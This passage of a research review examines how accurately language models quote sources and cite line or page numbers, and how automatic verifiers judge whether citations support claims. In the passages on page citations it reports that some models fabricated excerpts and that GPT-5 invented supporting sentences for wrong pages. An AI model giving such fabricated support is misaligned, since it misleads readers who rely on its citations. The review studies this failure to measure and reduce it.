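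Errors in the check caused some of the failures. The database stored quotation marks with an extra backslash, so a genuine quotation that contained a quotation mark could fail. For one of the traits, the software searched a field that had never held the source text. Excluding that trait raised the share of matches to 93.49%.

The results also depend on the model and on how strict the check is. Kartáč and colleagues found 93.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts word for word on the cited lines, but only 41.5% of those from Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.4 often shortened its excerpts with an ellipsis, and its match rate rose from 80.2% to 92.6% when the check allowed for this. For most models, the excerpts that still failed were mainly faithful paraphrases or differed only in formatting. Mistral Small 4 was the exception, with more than 14% of its excerpts wholly or partly fabricated. A model classified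 the failed excerpts, and it agreed with human labels on 89% of a sample of 100.

A looser check rejects fewer genuine quotations but lets more errors through. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether a paper's contributions are new, accepts a quotation if its matching score exceeds 0.6. If the system judges that an earlier paper refutes a contribution but cannot find the quoted evidence, it downgrades that judgment. With a threshold like this, a quotation of line 42 that gave the first loss value as 2.21 instead of 2.31 would probably pass, since nearly all the other words match.

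Software can also repair a quotation by replacing it with the most similar passage in the source. When Yeginbergen and colleagues did this, the overlap with the reference passages rose from 12.8 to 61.9 for one model on general questions, but fell from 28.8 to 20.9 for the other model on biomedical questions.

Quotations joined from two places are harder to judge. *GRACE* (2026) reports that, while a dataset on Canadian law was being built, its model often combined the opening words of a provision with one of its later subparagraphs. This is a legitimate way to quote a statute, but a simple search would reject it as fabricated. The dataset therefore has a separate category for quotations whose fragments all appear word for word in the act, and it excludes questions with quotations that matched only in part or not at all.

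In a scientific paper, the same allowance could let through a false quotation. "We trained … larger models" joins fragments from lines 41 and 43 of the excerpt, so it passes the check even though it contradicts line 43. A program could flag joined quotations for review or require the fragments to come from the same sentence, but the second rule would reject a fair quotation that combines lines 41 and 42.

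An unbroken quotation can also mislead by omitting something the claim depends on. Line 42 alone is a genuine quotation, but without line 41 it can't confirm claim A. This kind of omission appears to be common. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and told them to back every claim with a verbatim quotation. Claude Opus 5 provided at least one genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but according to a model acting as judge, the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%.

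Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's other quotations supported part of the claim. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. So the evidence was usually in the text the model had read, but the model had quoted too little of it or the wrong part.

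## How often line and page references are right

A model that cites lines 41–42 for a claim has to find the line numbers of a given passage. To check the citation, it has to find the text at those line numbers. A program with the numbered file can do both lookups exactly. For language models they are separate skills, and a model can be fairly good at the first and poor at the second.

### Looking up lines in court transcripts

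In *BLT*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested models on depositions, transcripts of sworn testimony that lawyers cite by page and line. They took 33,176 lines from real court filings and renumbered them in case a model had seen the originals in training. The model had to give the number of a quoted line in one task and the exact text of a line, given its number, in the other.

A 2024 revision added GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o returned the wrong text for 13% of requests even when the transcript was a single page of 15 lines. Accuracy fell steeply on longer transcripts:

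| Transcript length | GPT-4o, finding the number | GPT-4o, finding the text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finding the number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finding the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 pages | 88% | 84% | 96% | 80% |
| 5–15 pages | 79% | 37% | 75% | 66% |
| 25–40 pages | 59% | 17% | 69% | 36% |
| 30–80 pages | 50% | 17% | 72% | 35% |
| 100–130 pages | 65% | 16% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 120–140 pages | 53% | 10% | Not tested | Not tested |

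These transcripts have 25 lines per page, so the row for 25–40 pages covers 625 to 1,000 lines and is probably closest to a full paper. Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The scores may also be too high, because the test questions were already online when these two models were trained.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked GPT-4 1,000 times for the text at a given line of a one- or two-page transcript. It made 243 errors, most of them near misses. In 166 cases it returned the wrong line. A separate table breaks these down by position and lists 81 answers from the line before and 39 from the line after, though its counts add up to 174 rather than 166. In another 48 cases GPT-4 returned the right line plus part of a neighbouring one, such as the whole sentence when the line held only its last word.

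In 1,000 requests for the number of a given line, GPT-4's errors were mostly in the opposite direction. It gave the next line's number 76 times and the previous line's number 12 times.

The two patterns may have the same cause. In numbered text, the words of line 41 stand between the labels "41" and "42". A model that pairs those words with the label after them will answer 42 when asked which line they are on, and will return them when asked for line 42. Each is the more common error for that type of question. Blair-Stanek and colleagues did not test this explanation. For claim A, the same error would produce a citation to lines 42–43, which leaves out the line about the warm-up and adds one about larger models.

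Small changes to the prompt had large effects. GPT-4 found the right number in 82 of 100 short transcripts when the question came at the end and in 99 when it came at the start. But moving the question to the start lowered accuracy on 7 of the benchmark's 11 tasks. Adding an opening sentence to explain that the line numbers matter raised the transcript score from 82 to 93. Telling GPT-4 not to return anything from the neighbouring lines lowered its score at finding text from 78 to 62.

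Training helped much more. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo (training it further) on 9,900 examples from the benchmark's shortest-document version raised its accuracy on short transcripts from 53% to 100% for finding numbers and from 32% to 99% for finding text. The same program produced the training and test questions, and the test documents were as short as the training ones, but the result does show that even a weak model can learn to match lines to their labels over a page or two.

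A model can also misquote a passage after locating it correctly. In a related task, Blair-Stanek and colleagues made a small change to a section of the US Code, such as adding one to a number, and asked for the text of that section. GPT-4-turbo returned the original wording in 44 of 1,000 cases, presumably because it had learned the statute in training. The same error could occur with a paper in which a value has been corrected, if the model has memorized the earlier version.

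### Tests of newer models

In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) ran a similar test on models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. The main text was a 2,800-sentence transcript of the US Congress, about 120,000 tokens long, with a start and end time in milliseconds for each sentence. Given a quotation of one to ten sentences, the model had to return the quotation's start and end times. These times work much like line numbers, since the model has to copy the labels attached to the right text.

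Accuracy depended heavily on the layout of the transcript and the position of the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct about 37% of the time when the times were printed before each sentence and the question came at the end. Its accuracy was about 89% when the times were printed after each sentence and the question came at the start. Letting the model reason (write out intermediate steps) before answering raised these figures to 72–77% and 95–96%, respectively.

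Off-by-one errors also depended on the layout. In the comparison of six models, 12–16% of answers were off by one sentence when the times came first and the question last, compared with only about 5% in the better layout. This fits the idea that models tend to pair text with the label after it, though McCammon changed several things at once. Anyone numbering a paper for an agent could test putting labels at the end of each line.

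The best of these scores are well above GPT-4o's 53% at finding numbers in transcripts of 120–140 pages. The tasks differ too much for the gap to measure progress, but long texts no longer seem a serious obstacle to this skill. Gemini 2.5 Flash still averaged about 84% on exact quotations when McCammon joined transcripts into inputs of 900,000 tokens, far longer than a typical paper.

An agent citing a paper usually has a claim in its own words, not an exact quotation. When McCammon altered some quotations slightly, for example by writing "U.S." for "United States", accuracy fell by 4–10 points on average. A claim normally differs from its source more than these altered quotations did. The drop was smaller if a program first searched for similar strings and gave the model only a short excerpt around the best match. This raised accuracy by 4–50 points, with the largest gains for the weaker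 models. For exact quotations, McCammon recommends not using a model at all.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how often current models give the right line numbers in scientific papers. Most of the studies that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed used units larger than lines. The closest evidence is probably the veterinary test by Kartáč and colleagues, which checked whether each excerpt appeared on the lines the model cited. A match shows that the excerpt and the line numbers agree, but the model could still have chosen the wrong passage.

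The share of cited line numbers that exist is a poor substitute for the share that are right. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) measured how often models attached their code review comments to a valid line, whether or not it was the right one. They did so 91.1% of the time when the code included line numbers and 90.5% of the time when it didn't.

### Page references

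*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested page citations by six models released in 2026 from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families. The models answered questions about scanned forms, letters and reports, and had to cite a page for each answer. Among claims that contained the correct answer, 45–61% cited a page outside the known set of correct pages, depending on the model. The larger model in a family was not always more accurate.

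Those percentages are too high, because the same evidence can appear on a page that nobody had listed. Two annotators judged the disputed cases and confirmed 77% of the suspected errors. At that rate, roughly 40% of the page citations from all six models together were wrong, including some where the page supported only part of the claim. The models had still found the right answer in all of these cases.

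AtomCite is a system for finding and repairing such errors. For each citation it works as follows:

1. Software separates the answer into claims and their cited pages.
2. One model call compares the claim with the text of the cited page, as read by optical character recognition (OCR), and another compares it with an image of the page.
3. If only one of the two checks confirms the claim, the image check usually decides. The system flags outright contradictions and leaves those claims in place.
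4. If the claim fails, the system looks for support up to two pages before and after.
5. It keeps the citation, changes the page number or removes the claim.

Qian and colleagues tested AtomCite on 928 citations. Of these, 318 were correct, 362 had the wrong page, and the rest had claims that were invented, altered or only partly supported. AtomCite judged 93.0–93.7% of the citations correctly, depending on the underlying model. Rejecting every citation would have scored 66%. Asking the same models directly in one call scored 82–88%, and the best earlier method, CiteEval-Auto, scored 88–89%. Versions of AtomCite that saw only OCR text reached at most 90.5%, mainly because they rejected correct citations when the OCR had missed something on the page.

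AtomCite's repairs raised the share of correct citations from 34% to 87–90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims, but much of the gain came from deleting claims. When the right page was within two pages of the cited one, AtomCite found it in 68–73% of cases. For 111 of the 362 wrong-page citations, the right page was further away, so AtomCite's rules required deleting a true claim because its page number was wrong. An earlier method, CiteFix, found the right nearby page more often (80.5%), but it can't remove invented claims, and only half of its citations were correct after repair.

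Models did less well at noticing wrong pages in a test on legal citations. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs and altered some of them. The easy alterations replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, while the hard ones changed only the page. A model was then given the paragraph containing the citation, along with the text of the cited page, and judged whether the page supported the paragraph's claim.

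Across 14 model configurations, models caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Some results for court opinions:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% |
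| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% |

GPT-4o caught more wrong page references than any other model, but it also rejected about a third of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected few citations, whether correct or wrong. Newer models were not consistently better.

GPT-5 often accepted a wrong page and invented support for the claim. In one case, Verma moved a citation from page 364 to page 371 of a ruling about a Trump casino's finances. The claim quoted a principle about reading statements in context, but page 371 discussed competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the new page and cited a sentence about context that wasn't on it. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page expressly supported the claim.

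Many of the altered citations came with a verbatim quotation. In 92% of the ones GPT-5 missed, the quotation was absent from the cited page, so a string search would have caught them. Verma instead tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just for being on topic. On court opinions, GPT-5 then caught 68.8% of the wrong pages, but it also rejected 16.9% of correct citations, up from 11.6%.

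These catch rates may somewhat understate the models' performance, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Three legal analysts reviewed a sample of only 23 citations from opinions and 23 from briefs, and agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

Like the pages of a ruling, the pages of a scientific paper share a subject and a vocabulary, so a model that accepts a page as support because its topic matches could easily take a page of the methods section as evidence for a result. Checking may be easier for a specific value, such as the loss in line 42, as it was for the short factual answers in AtomCite's documents. AtomCite's advantage from page images is less likely to carry over to scientific papers, because Qian and colleagues exclude PDFs produced directly by software. Most recent papers are PDFs of this kind, and they usually contain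 usable text. Images could still help with figures and badly parsed tables.

### How much text to put under one label

A system could avoid some near misses by labelling longer passages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, varied only passage length. They divided each document into numbered passages of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and had models answer 585 questions with citations to them. The models always received the whole document. Because longer passages put more text into each citation, they compared claims that cited similar amounts of text.

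Single sentences never gave the best citations. The table shows the passage length with the highest citation F1 for each model, and the gain over the shortest length compared:

| Sentences cited for the claim | Llama 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 4 (+22%) | 4 (+29%) | 4 (+35%) | 4 (+48%) |
| 8–15 | 4 (+67%) | 8 (+52%) | 8 (+79%) | 8 (+52%) |
| 16–31 | 8 (+2%) | 16 (+34%) | 4 (+70%) | 8 (+97%) |
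| 32–63 | 16 (+42%) | 8 (+39%) | 32 (+39%) | 16 (+5%) |

The shortest length was one sentence in the first two rows, two in the third and four in the last. Wang and colleagues conclude that passages of four to eight sentences are usually best, and they were in 12 of the 16 cases. But in seven of those 12, the best passage was the longest that could fit. A claim that cites four to seven sentences can't cite a passage of eight. These seven cases show that longer passages did better up to the limit, so the evidence for a peak at four to eight sentences comes mainly from the lower rows.

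Short passages often lowered the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones. For claims citing 16–31 sentences, GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.393 with two-sentence passages and 0.773 with eight-sentence passages, while Llama 8B's score barely changed.

One likely reason is that sentences depend on their neighbours. In one example, the model cited a sentence naming Alberic III but left out the sentences that gave the relationship it was reporting. A passage covering all of them would have supported the claim. Models also tend to find the right area but miss the exact sentences, which a longer passage is more likely to include. Passages can also be too long. For the two largest models, on claims citing 16–31 sentences, recall (how fully the cited text supports the claim) peaked at a passage length of eight sentences and then fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant text distracts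 the models.

The size of the gains is less certain. A passage counted as a correct citation if any part of it was relevant, which favours long passages. Recall doesn't have this bias, and its peak at eight sentences suggests that part of the effect is real. The comparison also matched claims by the amount of text they cited. A claim that cites eight separate sentences may be harder to support than one that cites a single block of eight, so the results could partly reflect the difficulty of the claims.

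Wang and colleagues also used half of the questions in each of their four datasets to choose one passage length, then tested it on the other half without matching the claims. Citation F1 was still 16–30% higher than with single sentences. Passage length hardly affected the correctness of the answers in any of the tests. All four models have open weights, and none is among the strongest current systems, which may handle single sentences better.

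When each sentence had its own label, the models did not cite sparingly, although short citations are supposed to be easier for people to check. Claims that cited 8–15 sentences pointed to about nine separate sentences on average, and only 30–39% of these were relevant. For a paper, labelling paragraphs and adding a short verbatim quotation might work for both models and readers, since software could use the quotation to find the exact lines.

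### Scoring a range of lines

Any measurement of line references needs a rule for answers that are partly right. Suppose that lines 41–42 are the correct reference for claim A, and that three agents cite line 42, lines 41–44 and line 43. Exact match rejects all three. Overlap scoring uses two fractions:

- Precision is the number of correct lines cited, divided by the number of lines cited.
- Recall is the number of correct lines cited, divided by the number of correct lines.

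F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or zero if the cited and correct lines don't overlap. A tolerance of one line can mean that both ends of the cited range must be within one line of the correct ends, or only that at least one cited line must be within one line of a correct one.

| Citation | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 | Both ends within one line | Any line within one line |
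|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 42 | No | 100% | 50% | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| Lines 41–44 | No | 50% | 100% | 67% | No | Yes |
| Line 43 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | No | Yes |

Lines 41–44 are a more useful citation than line 42 alone, although both have the same F1. A reader can check the whole claim in lines 41–44, despite two unneeded lines, but line 42 doesn't mention the warm-up. The stricter tolerance rule nevertheless accepts line 42 and rejects lines 41–44. Recall therefore matters more than precision for checking a claim, provided that the score also limits how much text an agent may cite.

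The looser tolerance rule accepts even line 43, which contains no evidence for the claim. That may be fair if a person will read the reference, because the right text is just above, but not if a program will fetch line 43 and pass it to a verifier. McCammon reports both an exact score and an adjusted one that allows errors of one sentence, which is more informative than either alone. Legal work can be stricter. Under the instructions in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a genuine quotation attached to the wrong page counts as a false citation.

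Mean recall doesn't show how often a model misses the correct passage entirely. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026), a model cited passages in clinical notes with a mean recall of 75%. It covered the correct passage completely in 53.3% of cases and missed it entirely in 11.4%. The paper also reports how much of each note the model cited, which matters because half of the notes had 33 words or fewer, so a model could get high recall by citing nearly everything.

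It is also useful to record the direction of the errors. If every reference in an answer is one line too high, the cause is more likely a difference in numbering than the model's choice of lines. A program can correct a consistent error like this, but not errors scattered in both directions.

All of these scores depend on knowing the correct lines. The task in *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) is to link answers to numbered sentences in clinical notes, and its prompts require the smallest set of sentences that contains all the relevant information. For claim A, that would be lines 41–42. But a paper may give the same result in its abstract, its results section and a table, and a reference to any of them could be right. When Qian and colleagues searched their documents for repeated evidence, they added 505 pages to the answers for 2,058 questions. Two annotators checked a sample of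 the added pages and agreed that only about 60% had fully equivalent evidence. A fair test on papers would need people to mark every set of lines that is enough to support a claim, and would score each citation against the set it matches best.

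## Deciding whether a passage supports a claim

Marking the lines that are enough to support a claim requires a rule for what counts as enough. Most evaluations judge support in three steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Pair each claim with the text it cites.
3. Judge whether that text supports the claim.

The first two steps may look like mere preparation, but either can change the verdict.

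### Splitting the answer and pairing its claims

The simplest method is to treat each sentence as one claim, but a sentence can make several claims, and its citation may support only some of them. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) require that the claims extracted from a sentence follow from it, cover everything checkable in it and keep the meaning they had in context. The claims don't have to be as small as possible, because splitting has no natural stopping point. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim per state, but a splitter could go on to extract "California exists".

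Removing a claim's context can reverse the verdict on it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views on a podcast about electric vehicles. A tool that splits sentences into claims might extract "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker could then find that Smith opposes regulating AI and call the claim false, although nothing contradicts the original sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore compare each claim with a version that includes as much context as possible. They gather evidence for both versions, and the missing context matters if the two verdicts differ.

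There can still be an error when the verdicts match. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" could be shortened from a sentence that calls Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A page about a different Miller, who designs buildings, would confirm the shortened claim.

In scientific answers, the splitter must also keep words such as "may" and "not". The splitting instructions in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) preserve negation, quantities and dates but exclude hedges. A splitter that followed them literally would turn the accurate sentence "A longer warm-up may help further (line 44)" into "A longer warm-up helps further", which line 44 does not support, and the agent would lose credit for the splitter's mistake. *TriQua* (2026) requires the splitter to keep "not" in the main relation of a claim rather than in a separate qualifier, where a checker might overlook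 it.

Methods for pairing claims with citations differ on whether a citation also covers uncited sentences before it. TREC, a yearly search-system evaluation backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests systems that write cited answers. A sample answer in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) has two uncited sentences about inclusion in sport, followed by a third that cites a passage. In the main results of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a citation covers only the nearest claim sentence before it, so the first two sentences would count as uncited. Under Onweller and colleagues' rule, the passage would have to support all three.

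### Citation recall and precision

Many automatic checks treat the third step as natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In a citation check, the premise is the cited text and the hypothesis is the claim. The cited text entails the claim if a reader who accepts the text should also accept the claim.

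*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to define two widely used measures for its benchmark, ALCE. Let *s* be a statement, which in ALCE is usually a sentence, and let *C* be the set of passages it cites. Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if an NLI model classifies the text *P* as entailing *s*, and 0 otherwise.

- The citation recall of *s* is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, with all the passages in *C* joined together. Otherwise it is 0.
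- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, *c* does not support the statement alone, and the other passages are enough without it.
- The citation precision of *c* is 1 if *s* has recall 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

The recall of an answer is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations. Suppose an answer consists of claim A, citing lines 41, 42 and 44, and claim B, citing line 42:

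| Claim | Cited line | Supports the claim alone? | Are the other cited lines enough? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | No | No, they don't give the 2,000-step warm-up | 1 |
| A | 42 | No | No, they don't give the loss values | 1 |
| A | 44 | No | Yes | 0 |
| B | 42 | No | There are none | 0 |

Claim A has recall 1 and claim B has recall 0, so the answer's recall is 1/2. Its precision is 2/4, because line 44 is irrelevant to A, and B's only citation belongs to an unsupported claim. If a citation could be precise without its claim having recall 1, B's citation would count as precise, since removing a passage can't leave enough support if there wasn't enough to begin with.

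The score for line 44 depends on lines 41 and 42 being enough to support the claim. If a judge needed the word "further" to read line 42 as a comparison, line 44 would count as precise, and the answer's precision would be 3/4.

ALCE does not require the smallest possible set of citations. Two passages that each support a claim alone both count, because human writers also cite several sources for important points. But ALCE can unfairly penalize passages that support only part of a claim. If line 300 of the paper repeated that the loss fell to 2.27, and claim A cited it along with lines 41 and 42, ALCE would count line 300 as irrelevant even though it confirms part of the claim.

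Gao and colleagues blame this gap for many of ALCE's false alarms. Human raters agreed with 85.1% of its recall verdicts but only 66.1% of its "irrelevant" verdicts. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human raters instead graded each citation as full, partial or no support. A partly supporting citation counted as precise if the cited pages together supported the whole statement and no single page did, so line 300 would get credit.

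ALCE can also score citations unfairly when a sentence makes two claims. If one passage supports both claims and another supports only one, ALCE treats the second passage as redundant. *ALiiCE* (2024) scores the claims separately, so the second passage gets credit for the claim it supports.

An answer can also score well on both measures and be nearly useless. Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. Recall and precision were both 98.7%, but these answers contained only 18.9% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore scores correctness separately.

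### How to count partial support

*SemanticCite* (2025) criticises simple supported-or-unsupported labels because they can't show that a source supports the core of a claim but not its details. Such partial support is common. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), people who judged citations from scratch found full support in 2,752 cases, partial support in 1,652 and none in 2,338. The support rate is 41% if only full support counts, 53% if partial support counts as half, as in the track's scoring, and 65% if it counts in full. In Jeong's audit, 39–50% of working citations had partial support, depending on the agent's model.

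Zhang, Chen and colleagues report two scores for their clinical answers, a strict one and a lenient one that also counts partial support. GPT-5.4's strict score was about twice Claude Opus 5's, but their lenient scores were nearly the same, at 98.3% and 97.7%.

Studies can also define "supported" differently. *InsightRAG* (2026) classes an overstated claim as partially supported, then reports full and partial support as a single rate, so Claim C could count as supported. For a statement to be "fully supported", Wang and colleagues' instructions to their judge require the passage to cover only "most information" in it, but another sentence in the instructions restricts the label to nearly identical wording.

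People also disagree about the boundary between "supported" and "partially supported". In *SimInter* (2026), a study of recommender systems, three annotators labelled 105 claims. In 32% of the pairwise comparisons, one annotator chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". The strictest annotator chose "supported" for only 24.8% of the claims. The annotators almost never disagreed about whether a source contradicted a claim. Models used as verifiers disagree too, and *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats any single verdict as uncertain.

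### Hard cases in scientific text

Scientific claims often fall on this boundary because their meaning depends on conditions and degrees of certainty. In the examples below, a strict judge requires the cited text to contain every detail of the claim, including its scope and strength, while a lenient judge requires only the main point. Apart from the numbered lines, the cited texts are also invented.

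| Problem | Cited text | Claim | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | Line 44 | "A longer warm-up helps." (claim C) | Rejects | Accepts |
| Wider scope | Lines 41–42 | "Warm-up lowers validation loss." | Rejects | Accepts |
| Correlation told as cause | "Teams that used warm-up reported lower losses." | "Warm-up lowers the loss." | Rejects | Accepts |
| Evidence in a table | A row reading "2,000, 2.27" | "With a 2,000-step warm-up, the loss was 2.27." | Rejects | Accepts |
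| Someone else's result | "An earlier study found that warm-up made no difference." | "Warm-up makes no difference." | Rejects | Accepts |
| Distant lines | Line 42 | Claim A | Partial support | Accepts |
| Near-identical contradiction | Line 43 | "The authors tested larger models." | Rejects | Rejects, if it notices "not" |

The lenient judge accepts claim C because it has the same subject and direction as line 44. The strict judge rejects it because the claim drops the hedge "may". The strict verdict seems better for scientific work, because anyone deciding whether to use a longer warm-up needs to know that the benefit is only a guess.

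**Wider scope.** The claim doesn't mention a model size, so the lenient judge assumes the writer left it out. The strict judge reads a general statement in the present tense as covering all models, while lines 41 and 42 cover one small model. Claim A doesn't give the size either, but its past tense and exact figures show that it reports one experiment. The error in Claim B is easier to catch because the claim names a size that the paper did not test.

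A claim may present a correlation as a cause. Here, the passage and the claim both link warm-up to lower losses, so the lenient judge accepts the claim. The strict judge objects that the teams using warm-up may also have had better data or larger models. Claim A also uses a causal verb, "lowered", but its experimenters set the warm-up themselves, so the verb is justified if nothing else differed between the runs.

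**Evidence in a table.** The two numbers are hard to interpret without the column headings, which may be many lines higher or missing from the extracted text. The strict judge can't tell from the row that 2.27 is a validation loss, while the lenient judge assumes it from the claim. Citing the headings along with the row would satisfy both judges. Schreieder and colleagues report that 96% of studies cite text and that evidence in tables or images remains largely unexplored.

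When a passage reports another study's result, the lenient judge treats the result as the paper's own. For the strict judge, the passage supports only the claim that the earlier study reported that result. The paper may mention the study to dispute it, or may have misreported it. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a review of 15 studies that put the rate of such errors in the literature at 14.5%, most of them serious. *GhostCite* (2026) cites an estimate that authors copy a substantial share of their citations from other papers without consulting the original. An agent should therefore open and cite the earlier study, or state that the result is second-hand.

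**Distant lines.** The lenient judge fills in the missing warm-up from the claim. Adding line 41 fixes this example, but in a real paper the experimental setup may be hundreds of lines away. The agent then has to cite both places, and the judge has to read them together. ALCE joins the cited passages, but *ALiiCE* notes that the joined text can be too long for the NLI model. The TREC 2024 assessors judged only the first passage cited for each sentence, so they could have given claim A at most partial credit.

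Both judges should reject a claim that contradicts the passage in nearly identical words, but a check based on shared words could pass it. Even when a judge notices the contradiction, the label may not show it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, "partial support" includes statements that the source partly confirms and partly contradicts. The annotators in *Where did you get that?* (2025) answer a separate question about whether the source refutes the statement. This second label would be useful for scientific papers, where a reversed result is usually worse than a missing detail.

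### CiteEval and the case against plain entailment

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that entailment is a poor measure of citation quality, partly because it considers only the cited text. In the paper's example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the statement, so the citation gets full marks for entailment even if the agent had also retrieved a physics book. Conversely, a citation that partly supports a statement can get the lowest precision score even if no better source was available.

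They also object that some sentences don't need a citation, such as those that repeat the question, draw a conclusion from earlier sentences or report that the documents contain no answer. ALCE gives these sentences zero recall if they are uncited. LongCite's scoring method gives them full marks, which inflates the scores of long answers.

To build a test set, Xu and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from four models. Annotators first decided whether each sentence came from the retrieved passages, the question, earlier sentences or the model's own knowledge. For sentences based on the passages, they corrected the citations and gave a reason for each change, such as missing evidence or a more credible source. They then rated the original citations from 1 to 5. Three people annotated each answer, and their average rating became the gold label.

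An automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, follows the same steps with GPT-4o. It combines a rating that the model gives directly with one calculated from the corrections it proposes. The table compares several metrics with the human ratings of individual sentences, using the Pearson correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none:

| Metric | All sentences that need a citation | Only sentences that have one |
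|---|---|---|
| Recall as in ALCE, with an NLI model | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| AttriScore, strict version, with GPT-4-turbo | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| LongCite's recall, with GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| CiteEval-Auto, with GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.47 |

AttriScore scores each citation separately, and its strict version gives credit only if the passage fully supports the sentence. CiteEval-Auto clearly leads in the first column but is almost level with AttriScore in the second, so part of its advantage probably comes from detecting missing citations rather than from assessing support better. In the second comparison, its ranking of the sentences still matches people's rankings much more closely than AttriScore's does (0.44 versus 0.28).

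The choice of model may also matter, since LongCite's recall metric, which used GPT-4o, did much better than ALCE's, which used an older NLI model. The comparison also favours CiteEval-Auto because its instructions contain the criteria that the human raters used, while the other metrics were designed to measure only support.

A single rating combines how well the passage supports the claim with how good the source is. Someone checking a scientific answer can't tell from a 3 whether the passage lacks part of the evidence or the agent overlooked a better paper. The list of corrections shows which, so it may be more useful than the rating.

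### Support and truth

A passage can fully support a false claim. If someone had accidentally swapped the two loss values when writing line 42 of the invented paper, claim A would be false, but lines 41 and 42 would still support it.

The ALCE experiments also showed that more accurate answers can have weaker support from their citations. On one set of everyday "why" and "how" questions, ChatGPT's answers covered 18.6% of the expected points when it answered from memory and 12.0% when it read retrieved passages. But when software added citations to the answers from memory, the cited passages supported only 15.5% of the statements, compared with 51.1% for the answers based on passages.

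Research agents risk citing retracted papers even when they check that a passage supports a claim. A paper withdrawn for fabricated data still contains the sentences that support its claims, so a citation to it passes the check. According to *sciwrite-lint*, language models have no access to a paper's retraction status when they write, and they cite retracted papers as readily as any others. An agent with search tools could look up the status, but this would be a separate check.

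## How far automatic support checkers can be trusted

A large evaluation can involve thousands of sentences with citations, too many for people to check, so it usually relies on an automatic verifier to judge whether the cited sources support them. The verifier's mistakes then affect the evaluation's results.

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of verifier matters. Four open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters answered ScholarQABench questions that draw on several papers. Each model ran with OpenScholar's prompts, with PaperQA2's prompts and in a baseline without retrieval. The team fixed the retrieved passages, so the results exclude errors in the agents' own searches. Five verifiers then judged the cited sentences.

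The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Differences between the outputs explain a little of this spread, since the 3% comes from the baseline. But on the same outputs, the strictest verifier's rate was three to six times that of the most lenient. Jeong's two judges also gave different rates of wrong-paper citations. Two papers that report 5% and 15% may therefore have studied equally reliable agents.

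### Agreement on what to flag

Three of the verifiers judged the same 300 citations from the agents' answers. AttrScore-3B is a small model trained to judge attribution, DeBERTa-NLI is an entailment model, and GPT-4o is a general model that received instructions for the task. For each pair, Goo and colleagues calculated agreement on flags as twice the number of citations both verifiers flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

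| Pair | Citations each flagged | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
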